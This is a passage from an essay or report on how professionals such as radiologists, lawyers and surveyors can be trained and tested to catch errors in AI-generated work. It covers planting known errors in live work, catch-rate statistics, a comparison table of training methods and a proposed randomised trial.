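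Planted images can also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this may undermine the method, and they tested how it affects security officers in a simulated screening task. If an officer recognises planted threats by their odd edges, a high score is weak evidence that the officer can detect real bombs.

Airports limit screening time as well as planting threats. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that the European Union limits officers to 20 minutes of screening at a time to keep their performance from declining, although little is known about how performance changes over time. Few law firms limit how long someone may review AI drafts.

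A clinic could plant errors by adding stored scans, including some with cancers the software missed, to a radiologist's ordinary list. It should not remove a correct mark from a current patient's scan, because the radiologist might then miss a real tumour. The system would have to reveal each planted case before anyone acted on it. If one case in 50 were planted, the radiologist would spend about 2% of their time on planted cases.

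Planting errors would be harder in a law firm because lawyers may share parts of a document before they finish checking it. Software could alter the description of one ruling in a research memo and reveal the change when the lawyer signs it off, but by then the lawyer might have emailed the false statement to a client. The firm could more safely plant errors in copies of old memos whose faults it has already established. In either setting, the errors should be ones that the tool has actually made, and staff would need to know how managers will use the results.

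Someone who checks many outputs would see enough planted errors to estimate their catch rate. A practitioner who checks 40 outputs a day for 200 days a year would check 8,000. If one in 50 contained a planted error, that would be 160 errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about 8 percentage points either way. After three months, the estimate would be good only to within about 15 points. A surveyor who checks five AI reports a week would never see enough planted errors for a reliable estimate.

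Planted errors may also lead people to reject more correct work, because they come to expect faults. Suppose 1% of those 8,000 outputs contain a real error, and planting errors raises the catch rate from 50% to 60%, so the practitioner catches eight more real errors. If the share of correct outputs that the practitioner wrongly rejects also rises from 0.5% to 1%, that adds about 40 wrongly rejected outputs. Planting errors is then worthwhile only if missing a real error does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

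### How the methods compare

| Method | Effect on catching errors | Effect on false overrules | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy course | Unknown for doctors, since the Pakistani trials had no untrained group | Unknown | Unknown |
| Warning | People follow fewer wrong suggestions | Unclear | Reduced copying of the AI's mistakes immediately afterwards |
| Practice with failures | Large in small experiments, but specific to the kind of failure | Unknown | At least two hours |
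| Classroom exercise with debriefing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DEFT-AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Planted errors in live work | Measures the catch rate; effect on real errors hard to establish | May increase them | Probably only while planting continues |

Practice with failures has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from students looking after a simulated spacecraft. It is also the only method here that researchers have compared directly with a warning and found to be better. If a profession requires only a course, there is little evidence that this will improve checks that depend on judgement.

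### A trial that would separate them

A useful trial would randomly decide whether each practitioner takes a literacy course, whether they practise with failures, and whether they meet planted errors at work. That gives eight combinations, from none to all three. Everyone would get the same short warning. Because each person contributes to all three comparisons, the trial would need about half as many people as one with a separate group for each method and another with none.

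The researchers would test everyone before the training, then a month and a year after it. The tests should include kinds of error people had practised on and kinds they had not, since the Berlin experiments suggest that the difference matters. The errors should come from a tool's real failures and be about as rare as they are in practice, unlike those in Qazi and colleagues' trial of traffic-light cues.

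If 80 practitioners each checked 500 outputs, ten of which were wrong, each side of each comparison would include 400 errors. That is about enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. The trial could easily detect a rise in the false overrule rate from 2% to 3%. It would need more people if practitioners varied widely in ability, as they probably would, or if one kind of training changed the effect of another.

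A professional body could run much of this without changing its rules. RICS requires annual training but sets no syllabus, so it could randomly assign willing firms to either a conventional course or an hour of checking faulty valuations. Surveyors from both groups could then value houses that have since sold, using software that is sometimes wrong.
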